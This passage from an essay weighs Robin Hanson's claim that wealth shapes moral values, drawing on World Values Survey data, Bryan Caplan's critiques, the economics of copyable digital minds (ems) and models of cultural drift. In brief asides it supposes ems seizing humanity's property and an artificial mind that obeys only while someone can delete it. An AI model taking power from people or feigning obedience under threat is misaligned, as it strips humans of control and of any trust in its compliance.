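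Rich countries also tend to share a history, so the effects of wealth and history can't be separated exactly. In a similar analysis, Inglehart and Welzel found that economic conditions could account for 26 to 76 percent of the differences in self-expression values, depending on whether one attributes the overlap to history or to economics. For secular-rational values, the range was 20 to 33 percent for economic conditions and 43 to 56 percent for cultural heritage.

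To see how values change as a country grows richer, we need to follow it over time rather than compare different countries at one moment. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), populations become more secular and self-expressive as they grow richer, while countries keep much the same positions relative to one another. In Canada and Hong Kong, for example, income per head rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020, according to Jackson and Medvedev's *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024). Acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong.

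Canada and Hong Kong both moved in the direction Hanson would expect. But Hong Kong in 2020 was twice as rich as Canada had been in 2000 and still less accepting, so income alone does not set the level of tolerance.

Sudden changes in wealth would be better evidence, because culture and institutions have less time to change along with them. Hanson writes in *Testing Moral Progress* that a nation with an unusual jump in wealth gets an unusual jump in the values that go with it, but he gives no figures or examples. The Gulf oil states don't fit this claim well. Jackson and Medvedev note that rising wealth has not brought religious decline in Middle Eastern countries, and in some has gone together with rising religiosity. They suggest that countries such as Saudi Arabia and Qatar may not have been rich for long enough, or that Islam may have become a way for Arab countries to distinguish themselves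 from the West after colonial rule.

The former Soviet Union is the natural case for studying sudden losses. Inglehart has argued that life in Russia became less secure after communism collapsed, and that declining security pushes people back toward survival values. Russia did have the lowest self-expression score of the 64 societies around 2000. But it was also more secular than Finland or the Netherlands, and a return to farmer values should have brought back religion and deference too. We can't tell from a single score how far Russians had moved, though, and they may have been even more secular before the collapse.

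### The countries that don't fit

*Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, an analysis of 65 societies, found evidence of both massive cultural change and distinctive traditions that survive it. The United States is the best-known example of a tradition surviving wealth. Around 2000 it was more traditional than any other country in the table above except Mexico and Pakistan. Its high self-expression score partly offsets this on Hanson's combined axis, but it still ranked below Greece, the Czech Republic and Slovenia, all much poorer countries.

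Inglehart and Welzel attribute this to a heritage that English-speaking countries share. After allowing for income, industry and communism, they find that these countries score 0.72 lower on secular-rational values than expected. In their formula, that is about the effect of a $10,000 fall in income per head. But when they used this heritage to predict Britain's score, they got −0.67, and the actual score was 0.26. Speaking English and having been ruled from London therefore can't fully explain why Americans remain religious and patriotic.

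Other regions differ more from what would be expected from their economies and politics. Countries with a Confucian heritage score 1.25 higher than expected on secular-rational values, and countries in sub-Saharan Africa score 0.95 lower. The gap between these two deviations is more than half the gap between Pakistan's score and Japan's. China was poor in 2000, yet it scored nearly as high as Spain on Hanson's wealth axis.

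Inglehart and Welzel gave their model a fairly hard test by predicting the scores of twelve countries that the survey had not covered before. The average error was 0.34 points, compared with 0.99 for guessing the world average every time. This is impressive, but part of the accuracy comes from regional adjustments, which they had calculated from neighbouring countries' answers in earlier waves. The result for Jordan, for example, shows that it resembles other Islamic countries but doesn't explain why.

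### Are countries growing apart?

If values follow wealth, countries that become equally rich should come to agree. Jackson and Medvedev tested whether national values were converging, using answers to 40 questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each question, they measured the spread of the national averages and whether it had grown.

The spread of opinion between countries had grown on 27 of the 40 questions, with the biggest increases on questions about tolerance and obedience. It grew by 141 percent on homosexuality, 94 percent on prostitution and 61 percent on euthanasia. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 percent in the country's first survey to 18 percent in its latest, while the share of Pakistanis who did so rose from 32 percent to 49 percent.

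The set of countries in the survey has changed, which could have produced a false trend. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis on 33 countries that took part in each of the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries' values diverged between the 1990s and the 2000s but no further by the 2010s, so the divergence was not just a result of the changing set of countries, though it has slowed.

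Values could diverge in this way for a time even if wealth drove every change. Inglehart and Welzel's formulas relate values to income in dollars, and a rich country that grows by 50 percent gains many more dollars than a poor one that does the same. Wealth is also still the best guide to which countries have similar values. On a standardised scale, similar income had an association of 0.59 with similar values in the latest wave, compared with 0.35 for geographical closeness and 0.15 for shared religion. The figure for closeness started at only 0.16, and neighbouring countries have been growing more alike even as values worldwide have diverged.

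A more serious problem is that wealth seems to affect values differently in different places. Richer European countries had values further from the world's median, but Jackson and Medvedev found no significant link of this kind in Asia or Africa. They suggest that growing wealth made Western countries more tolerant but did not have the same effect in most others.

Their measure can't quite establish this, because it shows how far a country is from the median but not in which direction. A traditional Asian country that grows rich and becomes more tolerant will first move closer to the median, and so count as less distinctive, even though its values have followed its wealth as Hanson would predict. But Jackson and Medvedev also found that average support for these tolerant values stayed about level in Asia and Africa while it rose elsewhere. The same gain in income also went with a smaller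 change in Hong Kong than in Canada. Between 2000 and about 2020, the share of people who named responsibility as important to teach children rose from 19 to 52 percent in Hong Kong and fell from 53 to 47 percent in Canada.

### Is wealth the cause?

Hanson thinks wealth shapes a society's values. Roads and television sets also vary with national wealth, and wealth plainly causes them more than they cause it. Since wealth is the main source of a society's power, he expects it to cause most of the things that vary with it. This is a reasonable starting point, but people don't buy attitudes to divorce the way they buy roads and televisions.

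Values could instead cause wealth. Trust is the most plausible candidate, because people who trust strangers can do business with them. Most of the other values differ between rich and poor countries in the opposite way from what we would expect if they caused wealth. For example, people in poor countries stress hard work, while people in rich countries stress leisure.

Inglehart and Welzel tried to check whether wealth came before values by using income from five years before the survey, and found that it predicted values slightly better than income in the survey year. This is weak evidence that wealth changes values. Nearly all the countries that were rich in 1995 were still rich in 2000, so the two measures are almost the same, and a lasting cause such as a Protestant past could have produced both the income and the values.

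Germany comes closer to an experiment. East and West Germans had a common history until 1945, then lived for four decades with different governments and standards of living. Around 2000, West Germans scored 0.60 higher on self-expression, as both Hanson and Inglehart would expect, and East Germans scored 0.27 higher on secular-rational values. But the two populations differed in politics as well as wealth, and Inglehart and Welzel's formulas predict this same pattern from communism. On Hanson's wealth axis, where the effects of communism nearly cancel out, West Germany was ahead by only 0.33.

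**Education** is another possible cause. The World Values Survey's account of the trend mentions prosperity, education, longer lives and smaller families, and countries usually acquire all four at about the same time. Jackson and Medvedev cite research that found more educated populations to be culturally closer to the United States. Schools may make people more tolerant by teaching them to consider other points of view, or they may simply pass on Western opinions through Western textbooks. In either case, a country that became rich without educating its people would not change much, though education might change a poor country a great deal.

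Inglehart emphasises security, arguing that people who grow up without worrying about food or violence take survival for granted and turn to other things. This fits well with Hanson's idea that wealth weakens fear, and treats wealth as one of several possible sources of safety. The theories differ more about timing. If people form their basic values when young and mostly keep them, a country's values change as secure young people replace less secure older people. Inglehart and Welzel say this has modest effects over five years and large ones over several decades.

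**Generational replacement** could therefore explain why the Gulf states have not yet become secular. But it is hard to reconcile with Hanson's claim that sudden jumps in wealth bring sudden jumps in values, because the older generation would still be alive and hold its old views. It is also hard to reconcile with his view that the same people change their minds as they grow richer. The difference would matter for any population whose members don't grow old and die, because new generations would not replace old ones.

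### Rich people and rich countries

The economist Bryan Caplan raised a different objection in a June 2016 review of *The Age of Em* on the economics site Econlib. Hanson had written that foragers' values resemble those of "rich/liberal" people today, and that subsistence farmers' values resemble those of "poor/conservative" people. Caplan replied that there is "near-zero correlation between income and conservatism". He thought it more accurate to say that rich people and societies are more socially liberal and more economically conservative.

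Caplan cited no data, and he concedes more in his second statement than his first suggests. Two real correlations in opposite directions can nearly cancel out. Most of what Hanson calls forager values are about sex, religion, authority and self-direction, and Caplan agrees that rich people are more liberal on these subjects. He disagrees with Hanson mainly about sharing. Foragers shared their food, so if rich people oppose redistribution, they differ from foragers in a way that matters to Hanson.

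In the exchange that followed on Econlib (2016), Hanson answered that he had just cited studies showing strong correlations between nations' culture and wealth, and had explained what he meant by conservatism. Caplan still complained that Hanson used the word in an unusual way and that readers needed to know Hanson's thought in detail to follow him. Caplan has some reason to complain, because *The Age of Em* applies the same axis to individuals and labels its ends liberal and conservative. But the book also says that wealth is not the main reason individuals hold liberal attitudes.

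Hanson had answered more fully a year earlier in *Testing Moral Progress*, writing that people who hold these values are not richer on average than their compatriots. He pointed out that other things also vary with wealth differently between nations than within them. Rich people save more than poor people, but rich societies don't save more than poor ones. Rich people spend a smaller share of their income on medicine than poor people do, while rich societies spend a larger share than poor ones. Fertility is much lower in rich societies, but about the same among rich and poor people within a society.

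The logic is sound. Let N be the average income of a person's country, I the person's own income, and V how far the person holds forager values. Then we can write

V = a·N + b·(I − N) + everything else,

where *a* measures the effect of living in a rich country and *b* the effect of being richer than one's compatriots. The two numbers need not be related. If *a* is large and *b* is zero, Swedes will be far more tolerant than Pakistanis, and a rich Swede will be no more tolerant than a poor one. Caplan's correlation is about *b*, and Hanson's theory of history needs only *a*.

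However, if money worked only through what each person could afford, *a* and *b* would be equal, because a dollar would have the same effect whether or not the neighbours had one too. A near-zero *b* therefore rules out any simple explanation in which people become tolerant because they personally can afford to. Hanson's three examples show that the effect of money can differ between nations and individuals, but they don't give a reason to expect a difference here. Each example probably has its own explanation. For instance, insurance and public hospitals may weaken the link between a person's income and medical spending, but they have no obvious equivalent for belief in God.

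The same distinction limits what experiments can teach us. A lottery is one of the best natural experiments on wealth, since chance decides who becomes rich, but the winner's society stays the same, so it measures *b*. The same is true of a programme that gives cash to some households in a village and compares them with the rest. If every household received the money, researchers could observe something nearer to *a*, though the schools, laws and television would remain those of a poor country. Recessions and oil booms affect whole nations, but most recessions are brief and small compared with the gap between Pakistan and Sweden, and the few countries that strike oil have distinct histories. The cleanest designs therefore measure *b*, which matters less to Hanson than *a*.

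So his reply to Caplan requires a cause that acts on whole societies. Public safety would be one, because rich countries protect their poor from famine and epidemics too. Schools and mass media would be others, because they reach both rich and poor. People also take many of their opinions from those around them, so a small effect of wealth on each person could grow into a large effect on the nation while leaving little difference between neighbours.

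Hanson's explanation, that wealth weakens fear, only partly meets this requirement. A rich man in a poor village should be less afraid of hunger and ostracism than his neighbours, which would make *b* greater than zero. Hanson might answer that the wealth of the people one lives among is what counts. In *The Age of Em* he writes that farming elites reverted to forager habits especially where many of them gathered near cities. A rich man surrounded by other rich people has no poor neighbours to tell him how to behave.

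## Would digital minds be poor, and would poverty make them more traditional?

Hanson thinks that ems would earn barely enough to exist, and that poverty would push them back toward farmer values. His claim about wages rests on ordinary economics and would hold for almost any mind that a computer can copy. His claim about values is less certain, because income predicts tolerance well but religion poorly across nations, and he applies that pattern to workers who would be poor without being hungry, cold or ill.

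### How copying would bring pay down

Suppose an em works as a lawyer for $100 a day, and the computer it runs on costs $10 a day in rent, energy and cooling. (These figures are invented.) Someone who makes a second copy gains $90 a day. The new lawyer competes with the old one, so legal fees fall a little, but another copy is still worth making when a lawyer earns $80 a day, or even $50. Copying stops only when a lawyer earns about $10 a day, so ems can end up poor even if nobody wants them to be.

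Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once ems from a thousand different humans compete for jobs and there are a thousand useful ways to adjust their minds. Good lawyers earn more than janitors today partly because they are scarce, but talent would not keep an em's wages high, because a brilliant em is as easy to copy as a dull one. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Hanson infers that ems would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than we do, because lawyers would no longer cost extra.

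In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson adds a share of the training cost to each em's running cost, along with whatever payoff is needed to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job. If a $1 million course trained an em that was then copied a million times, it would add only a dollar to the cost of each copy.

Economists call such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Bill Woolsey, commenting on Econlib, objected that Malthus relied on sexual desire to keep the population growing, and that birth control broke the link between the two. Profit would drive the growth of an em population instead, because an owner could put a new copy to work the same day, whereas human parents pay for a child for many years and seldom collect its wages.

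How many copies would it take? The research institute Epoch AI sets out the standard mathematics in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay on artificial general intelligence of any kind. Let output be

Y = A·L^a·K^b,

where A is the level of technology, L the number of workers and K the stock of equipment. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b. If a is 0.7 and nothing else changes, a tenfold rise in the number of workers multiplies the wage by 10^(−0.3), or about one half.

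Suppose that pay starts at 40 times running cost and halves each time the workforce grows tenfold. Pay must halve about 5.3 times to reach running cost, so the workforce must grow by a factor of roughly 210,000, which is about 18 doublings. If the workforce doubled every month, as Hanson expects the economy to do, this would take a year and a half. Hanson guesses that the whole em era might last only a year or two, and an em that runs a thousand times faster than a human would experience 1,500 years in those 18 months. On these numbers, ems would have a long history as well-paid workers before they became poor.

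Equipment would not stay fixed, but it would probably grow more slowly than the workforce, so wages would still fall. This is because investors can build either an ordinary machine or a computer for one more em, and the computer is the better investment as long as ems earn more than their upkeep (including a normal return on the computer). If equipment grew as fast as the workforce, and a and b add up to 1, wages would not fall.

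Better technology could also hold wages up. Epoch AI thinks it could do so for many years, as it has since the industrial revolution, but not forever, because even 1 percent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years. It estimates that the chance of *human* wages falling below what a human needs to survive is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. The industrial revolution is a less reassuring precedent for ems, which can be copied quickly. Productivity could grow faster than the population then because it takes about two decades to raise a worker.

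### Would anyone stop the copying?

In the passage on Econlib, Hanson assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that ems haven't organised to avoid competing with one another. A clan with a monopoly on some skill could keep its pay high by making few copies. If two clans had the skill, each would gain by making more copies than the other expected, unless they could enforce an agreement to limit copying.

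Even if most ems refused to make cheap copies, most ems could end up poor. A participant in *Superintelligence 18* proposed treating each family of copies as a single citizen, with one set of votes and a basic income, and leaving it to support its own members. Another replied that large families would have less for each member, and that most minds would live in such families. Suppose that 99 families keep to 10 members each and one grows to 10,000. The crowded family would then contain 91 percent of minds, even though 99 percent of families were comfortable.

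Laws could prevent this by limiting copies or setting a minimum wage. Hanson told io9 that such laws could raise wages but would put the places that adopted them at a disadvantage, and that employers would evade them with hidden copies of themselves. He thinks a limit on copying would need strong global coordination and extensive surveillance. Oesterheld tentatively expects more regulation than Hanson does. Hanson says he assumes little regulation partly because that case is easier to analyse.

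In Overcoming Bias' *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson also warns that high wages could lead to slavery. If an em costs $10 a year to run and the market wage is $100, an employer has a strong reason to steal a copy and force it to work in secret. He borrows the point from Paul Krugman's account of Russian serfdom, which arose mainly in the sixteenth century, when new land had made labour scarce and landlords wanted to stop peasants from bargaining. Hanson's remedy is to let wages fall until there is little to gain by enslaving anyone, but free ems would then lose nearly everything they would have gained from high wages. Rich countries, where wages are far above the cost of food, mostly rely on police and courts to prevent slavery, though Hanson can fairly answer that a computer running stolen ems would be harder to find than serfs working in a field.

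I think Hanson's argument about rival jurisdictions is strong if ems appear in a world of competing states, and weak if a few governments control the factories that make the hardware. It also matters what a law restricts. Caplan mentions that zoning could slow an em economy. If a city limits the number of computers but lets anyone copy ems freely, ems will compete for space on the computers, rents will rise, and the gains will go to the owners. If the city instead limits the number of copies and lets anyone build computers, ems can earn more than they cost. Regulation could therefore make the economy much smaller without making the typical em any richer.

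### Who would own the wealth?

Low wages make a population poor only if it has no other income. Caplan argued on Econlib that biological humans would be "fabulously wealthy" in Hanson's scenario, because they would own the assets from which the em economy grew. If foragers owned 90 percent of the industrial world's assets, he wrote, nobody would call them marginalised. Hanson largely agrees. He told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that all humans would have to retire but would collectively be rich. Humans without assets might have to live on charity.

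The wealth account therefore applies to humans as well as ems. If Hanson is right about values, humans should become more tolerant and less religious and have more leisure as they grow rich, while ems move the other way. Caplan complains that Hanson barely discusses the human changes in his book, such as how many children these rich people would have or what would become of their religions.

Human ownership might not last long. Caplan calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance over one calendar year, in which ems would live through millennia, would be around 40 percent. That figure corresponds to about 100 generations. Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic, but said he had offered "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would come after the em era.

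Ems could also own capital, and Hanson expects clans to save and invest together. But copying divides those savings among more ems. Take an em whose upkeep is 1, whose wage is 1 and whose investments pay 9. Its income is ten times its upkeep. If it copies itself until there are a thousand of it, and they share the investments equally, each has an income of 1.009. An em that wanted to stay rich would have to make few copies or give most of them no share of its capital. Capital could make some ems rich, but it would do little for the typical em unless something limited copying.

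### What Hanson expects ems to value

In passages that Oesterheld quotes from the book, Hanson thinks ems would have different values from people in industrial countries because ems would be poorer. He expects them to put more weight on religion, self-sacrifice, self-control, patriotism, marriage, politeness and hard work, and less on self-expression, tolerance, pleasure, travel and art. He also expects them to accept authority more readily, including hereditary elites and ranking by gender, age and class. War and unequal wealth would trouble them less, and they would ask for less sharing.

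He had given a further reason in *Forage vs Farm Future*, which was that religion, honour and politeness had helped turn foragers into farmers and might help ems adapt to stranger demands. Religious ems might more easily accept deletion when a newer version of them arrived, and low incomes might make it easier to enforce norms through fear. A reader replied that religious people are often less accepting of death than the stereotype suggests, and may worry more about damnation. The argument that religion is useful doesn't depend on ems being poor, because if religion makes ems easier to manage, employers might encourage it in well-paid ems too.

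Hanson has to adjust the forecast in several places. He expects ems to remain forager-like about sex, presumably because sex no longer produces children. This is sensible, but it makes attitudes to sex depend on its role in the economy rather than on income, which is closer to Morris's theory than to Hanson's. He also expects poverty to make ems more warlike and age to make them less so, since most would have lived at least fifty subjective years.

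Religion is the least certain part of the forecast. Hanson says that em values should resemble those of poor nations, but also that they may resemble those of Eastern nations, which are growing fast and may suit crowded places. These comparisons give opposite predictions about religion, because poor nations tend to be religious and Confucian countries are unusually secular. Oesterheld adds that religious people are apparently more productive but less innovative, so he finds it unclear whether an em economy would favour them.

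It is also unclear how ems would come to hold these values. Hanson expects the first ems to be copies of people at the peak of their careers, and most such people today grew up in safety and comfort. If Inglehart is right that people mostly keep the values of their youth, these ems would still hold forager values after their wages fell. Hanson also expects em children to be rare, so few new minds would grow up poor. Either ems would have to change their values as adults, as Hanson thinks people do when their incomes change, or employers would have to choose ems who already had farmer values.

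Caplan thinks employers would mostly copy "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life. If he is right, ems might look like farmers mostly because of whom employers chose to copy, rather than because ems were poor.

### Low income, insecurity and discomfort

A poor farmer had little to spare, could lose everything in one bad harvest, and was often hungry or sick. Hanson's ems would have the low income without the hunger and sickness. He writes that they need not suffer exhaustion, pain, grime or unexpected death, and that splendid virtual surroundings would cost little compared with running a brain. Whether poverty would make ems more traditional therefore depends on which part of a farmer's poverty made farmers traditional.

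If **low income** made people traditional, Hanson's forecast holds, but we have to decide what counts as income for an em. Its wage is small relative to its upkeep, but its income may be enormous if we value its palace and view at what a human would have to pay for them. Even by the first measure, an em at the top of Hanson's range, which earns four times its upkeep, may not be much poorer than an average human today. Topher Hallquist, in a comment on Caplan's review, put world output per person at about 5.5 times the cost of a minimal nutritious diet, and that multiple would be lower if we included housing and everything else people need.

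Poor nations also tend to have poor schooling, which may help keep them traditional. Ems would be poor but extremely well trained. Hanson compares their ability to that of billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

Insecurity is a better candidate than poverty for making ems more traditional, because Hanson's mechanism works through fear and Inglehart also attributes changes in values to safety. Whether ems would be insecure depends on their institutions. An em could keep archived copies of itself and retire cheaply, since the cost of running a mind is roughly proportional to its speed. An em that works for one calendar year at a thousand times human speed, and saves an amount equal to 1 percent of its running cost, could pay for ten years of retirement at human speed, ignoring interest. If clans guaranteed this, an em would have a safer old age than most farmers had, though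 a war or revolution could still end it.

Other ems might live in fear. One commenter on Overcoming Bias felt "sheer brutal terror" when imagining an em's life, because nobody needs the second-best expert when copies of the best one are cheap. An em that was no longer the best in its field could stop existing. Hanson also expects most ems to fear mind theft, in which someone steals a copy and tortures or enslaves it.

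Hanson weakens his own case by expecting ems to see the end of a short-lived copy as a stretch of time they choose not to remember. The experiments he cites on fear and conformity used reminders of death, and if ems come to see a copy's end this way, such reminders should affect them less than they affect us. Ems may instead fear expulsion from their team or disgrace for their clan, but the experiments don't test those fears.

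If the cause was **discomfort**, ems should keep their forager values however little they earn, as long as nobody hurts them. Caplan doubts that this condition would hold. He asks why owners wouldn't threaten ems with hunger and pain, since ems could be made to feel both. Hanson answers that employers today hardly ever use pain, and that threats of pain are useful only for routine physical work, according to research on motivation. Caplan replies that this research covers workers who are free to quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who were not, built the bomb quickly. He adds that punishment works badly when owners can't tell how much a slave is able to produce, but that owners of ems would know this very well because the ems would be copies of the same few people.

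Caplan is right that we can learn little about slaves from evidence about free workers. But one weapons project is weak evidence about creative work in general, and its scientists may have had other reasons to work hard. The disagreement depends mostly on whether ems could quit.

The table shows which values we should expect under each reading.

| Situation of the digital minds | If low income is the cause | If insecurity is the cause | If discomfort is the cause |
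|---|---|---|---|
| Earn only their upkeep; comfortable, with a guaranteed retirement | Farmer | Forager | Forager |
| Earn only their upkeep; comfortable, but deleted if they lose their jobs | Farmer | Farmer | Forager |
| Earn only their upkeep; owners threaten them with pain and often inflict it | Farmer | Farmer | Farmer |
| Well paid and comfortable, but an owner can delete them at any time | Forager | Farmer | Forager |
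| Well paid, comfortable and protected by law | Forager | Forager | Forager |

It's hard to tell from studies of nations which column is right, because rich countries are usually also safer and healthier. I would give most weight to insecurity. If that's right, a forecast of em values should begin with who can delete an em and what happens to one that loses its job. Wages matter mainly because an em with no savings has less protection if its clan or government fails it.

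Minds in the last row should move toward tolerance, leisure and self-direction, and away from religion and inherited rank, whichever column is right. Hanson accepts this for humans who keep getting richer, and it should hold for ems too. But in the long run he expects descendants to return to being "adaptive and poor". He thinks universal abundance requires a strict and lasting limit on population. Rich ems may find it difficult to keep enforcing such a limit, because they would have become more tolerant and less fond of obedience.

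Ems might also conform for reasons other than poverty. Hanson expects them to agree to sometimes be put in simulations they can't tell from reality. An em in an unusual situation would suspect a test, and so would be especially loyal. Farmers believed in gods who saw everything, and the possibility of a test would affect ems in a similar way, whatever they earned. This might change only their behaviour, but people who obey for long enough sometimes come to believe that obedience is right.

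### Minds that were never foragers

The wage argument also applies to digital minds that aren't copies of humans. Epoch AI extends it to any system that can do all human work, and thinks the energy needed to run such a system would eventually set the floor for wages. But the forecast about values depends on digital minds being descended from humans. Hanson told io9 that ems would deal with hierarchy and group politics much as humans do because they are "psychologically human". He expected ems to arrive before comparable AI partly because AI researchers had told him that in twenty years their fields had come only 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability. Progress since then has been far faster, so the first cheap copyable workers may well not be ems.

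An AI that wants only to press a red button has no forager values to return to. If it became rich, it would buy more time at the button, and if it became poor, it would press less often. Neither change would affect how tolerant or religious it is.

Threats could still affect such a mind. It can't press buttons after someone deletes it, so it has a reason to obey anyone who could delete it. But it would obey only as a means to an end, and would stop as soon as the threat ended. On Hanson's account, farmers came to believe that obedience was good. An artificial mind would come to believe this only if its makers had given it something like the human tendency to absorb the norms of those around it, or had trained it to value obedience directly. If they had trained it to value obedience, its wage would make no difference.

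## Could values wander at random?

A population's values might change even if its income stays the same and nobody learns anything. People who think this happens usually call it drift, but they use the word for at least three processes: chance differences in whom people copy, fashions led by people of high status, and movement away from the values that help a society survive. Only the first is random like a coin toss, and evidence for one process is often not evidence for another.

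### What people mean by drift

The idea of **sampling drift** comes from genetics. Suppose half the adults in a village think it shameful to lend at interest, and each child takes its view from one adult chosen at random. Neither view has an advantage, but the children will seldom split exactly in half, because some adults happen to have several imitators and others none. According to *Unbiased Cultural Transmission in Time-Averaged Archaeological Assemblages* (2012), drift occurs in every finite population, even when people also have reasons to prefer one view. It must therefore have some effect on moral views, though perhaps a tiny one.

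Fashion involves more than chance. *The Logic of Fashion Cycles* compares random copying with a simple status model, in which people copy a trait when they meet someone of higher status and drop a shared trait when they meet someone of lower status. No trait is better than any other, but we would still expect a new trait to spread to people of lower status, and the higher-status people who made it attractive to then drop it.

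**Drift in Hanson's sense** is broader. In a podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he uses the word for any change that neither a program nor selection causes. A program is a way of responding to circumstances, favoured by selection long ago, and he mentions reactions to crowding and to wealth as possible examples. His own explanation based on wealth might therefore describe a program. He would even count a society's steady, predictable move toward having no children as drift if neither selection nor an old program caused it.

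### How far a random walk goes

Take a value that we can score from 0 to 1, such as the share of people who think children should obey their parents. Suppose the score follows a random walk, moving up or down by about 0.05 in each generation. Ups and downs will partly cancel. If X₀ is the score at the start, Xₜ the score after t generations, and s the standard deviation of a single step, then

variance of (Xₜ − X₀) = t·s², so the typical distance is s·√t.

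The typical distance grows with the square root of the number of generations, because the variances of independent steps add up and the typical distance is the square root of the total variance. A random walk therefore takes four times as long to go twice as far. After 40 generations, or roughly a thousand years, the typical distance is 0.05 × √40, or about 0.32. Forty steps in the same direction would cover 2.0, which is more than the whole scale.

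Now suppose that a population has 25 such values, each moving independently. Its position is a point in 25 dimensions, so by Pythagoras' theorem it would move a total distance of √(25 × 0.32²), or about 1.6. About a third of the values would move by more than 0.32, and about a quarter by less than 0.1. A historian might mistake the values that barely moved for eternal moral truths, even though they had stayed nearly the same by chance.

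Two populations that start out alike and then lose contact will typically differ by 0.45 on each value after 40 generations, and by 2.2 overall. Kempe, Lycett and Mesoudi (2012), in *An Experimental Test of the Accumulated Copying Error Model of Cultural Mutation*, derive a similar prediction for stone handaxes. If each maker tries to copy the size of an earlier axe and makes small mistakes, the axe sizes in separate chains of makers will grow further apart.

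Real values don't move independently, as the survey axes show. If they move together, the typical overall distance is still 1.6, but the actual distance is much harder to predict, because either all the values have moved far or none have.

### Momentum, pushes and pulls

A pure random walk is the simplest case, and some variations on it matter a good deal for history. In the table, e is the random part of each step, with a standard deviation of 0.05 as before.

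| Kind of walk | Next score | Typical distance after 40 generations | What a historian would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Xₜ + e | 0.32 | Changes that don't help predict the next change; separate populations that keep growing apart |
| With momentum | Xₜ + r(Xₜ − Xₜ₋₁) + e | 0.62, if r = 0.5 | Long runs in one direction, then long runs in the other |
| With a constant push | Xₜ + m + e | 0.40 in the direction of the push, give or take 0.32, if m = 0.01 | Separate populations that mostly move the same way, but not equally far |
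| Pulled to a centre, c | Xₜ − k(Xₜ − c) + e | 0.11, if k = 0.1 and the walk starts at c | Scores that keep coming back; separate populations that stop growing apart |

Changes in values could have **momentum** if people join a cause because they see it gaining ground. Momentum makes values wander further and can produce several generations of apparent progress that later generations undo.

A **constant push** matters little at first but a great deal later, because the distance it moves values grows in proportion to time, while the typical random distance grows only with the square root of time. With the numbers in the table, the push overtakes the typical random distance after 25 generations. Even after 40 generations, about one population in ten would still have moved, overall, in the direction opposite to the push.

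A trait can change in one direction even if nobody prefers that direction. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* (Billiard and Alvergne, 2017) describes a model in which people copy an object's size with random errors proportional to that size. Copies are as likely to be too large as too small, yet the objects tend to shrink over time because people copy small ones more accurately. Something similar could happen to values if people remember some moral rules less accurately than others.

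A **pull toward a centre** limits how far values can drift. Hems, for example, can rise and fall, but people still have to walk and keep warm. In the table, the scores mostly stay within 0.11 of the centre however long the process lasts. If our genes make some values feel more natural than others, as Hanson's wealth account assumes, moral values may have a centre too.

It takes a very long record to tell a weak push from no push. With a push of 0.01 per generation and random steps of 0.05, the average change is two standard errors above zero only after 100 generations, or about 2,500 years. Tracking many values at once greatly shortens the record needed. With 25 independent values under the same push, four generations would be enough. But we seldom have 25 independent values, and societies that trade and read one another's books aren't independent either.

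### How chance copying depends on population size

For sampling drift, we can calculate how large the steps should be. The usual model is the Wright-Fisher model from genetics, which Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change*, apply to words. Each of the N members of a new generation independently picks one member of the old generation to copy. If a share p of the old generation holds some view, then the number who hold it in the new one follows a binomial distribution, and

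variance of the new share = p(1 − p)/N.

In an evenly divided village of 100 people, the standard deviation is √(0.25/100), or 0.05, so the worked example above could describe the views of one small village. The match is approximate because the steps get smaller as a view approaches 0 or 100 percent, and after 40 generations the typical distance is 0.29 instead of 0.32. The walk can also end when the last holder of a view dies, because nobody can copy the view after that and someone would have to think of it again.

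In a city of a million, the steps are a hundred times smaller, and the typical distance after 40 generations is about 0.003. Sampling drift should therefore have been strongest in small forager bands and should be negligible in a modern nation. Hanson must mean a different process by "drift", because he regards it as a modern problem.

We can check this against the survey's figures for Australia, where the share of people who valued obedience in children fell by 21 percentage points within about four decades. For chance copying to typically produce a change that large in one generation, N would have to be about five. If people chose again each year whom to copy, N could be about 200. Australia has many millions of people, so either something other than chance changed their minds or they were all copying the same small group.

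The second possibility isn't absurd. Guerrero Montero and colleagues point out that N in the model measures the size of the random fluctuations, and may have little to do with the number of people if some are much better connected than others. Suppose ten million people take their views from 100 preachers, and the next 100 preachers each copy one of these at random. The nation's values will then wander roughly as much as those of a village of 100. Broadcasting could have a similar effect. But people don't choose their preachers and broadcasters at random, and their reasons for listening to some and not others are a matter of status.

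The archaeologist Lewis Binford, one of the first to try to define cultural drift, thought it too weak to change norms. According to Billiard and Alvergne, he expected it to explain only minor differences between the objects that different groups made. The arithmetic suggests that he was right about large populations, though perhaps not about very small ones.

### Moral fashion

In *Beware Moral Fashion*, Hanson argues that fashion can change moral values. He first asks why a new haircut spreads as if it were an improvement, then disappears, leaving nobody better off. He thinks this happens because people admire those who start a trend or join it early. Starting a trend takes cleverness, good information and influence, whether or not the trend lasts. So ambitious people look for new trends to start, and leave old ones when too many people of low status have joined. A new fashion doesn't have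 to be better than the one it replaces, so long as it isn't clearly worse.

But people don't like to admit that they are following a fashion. They want to believe that the change they support is an improvement, which they can do only where it is hard to prove them wrong. Hanson thinks this is why there are fashions in music and furniture but hardly any in screws. Engineers mostly agree on what makes a good screw. Accountants likewise agree that profit is revenue minus cost, so the weight they give to costs doesn't change with fashion. Morals look more like music, because many considerations bear on them and people disagree about how much each should count.

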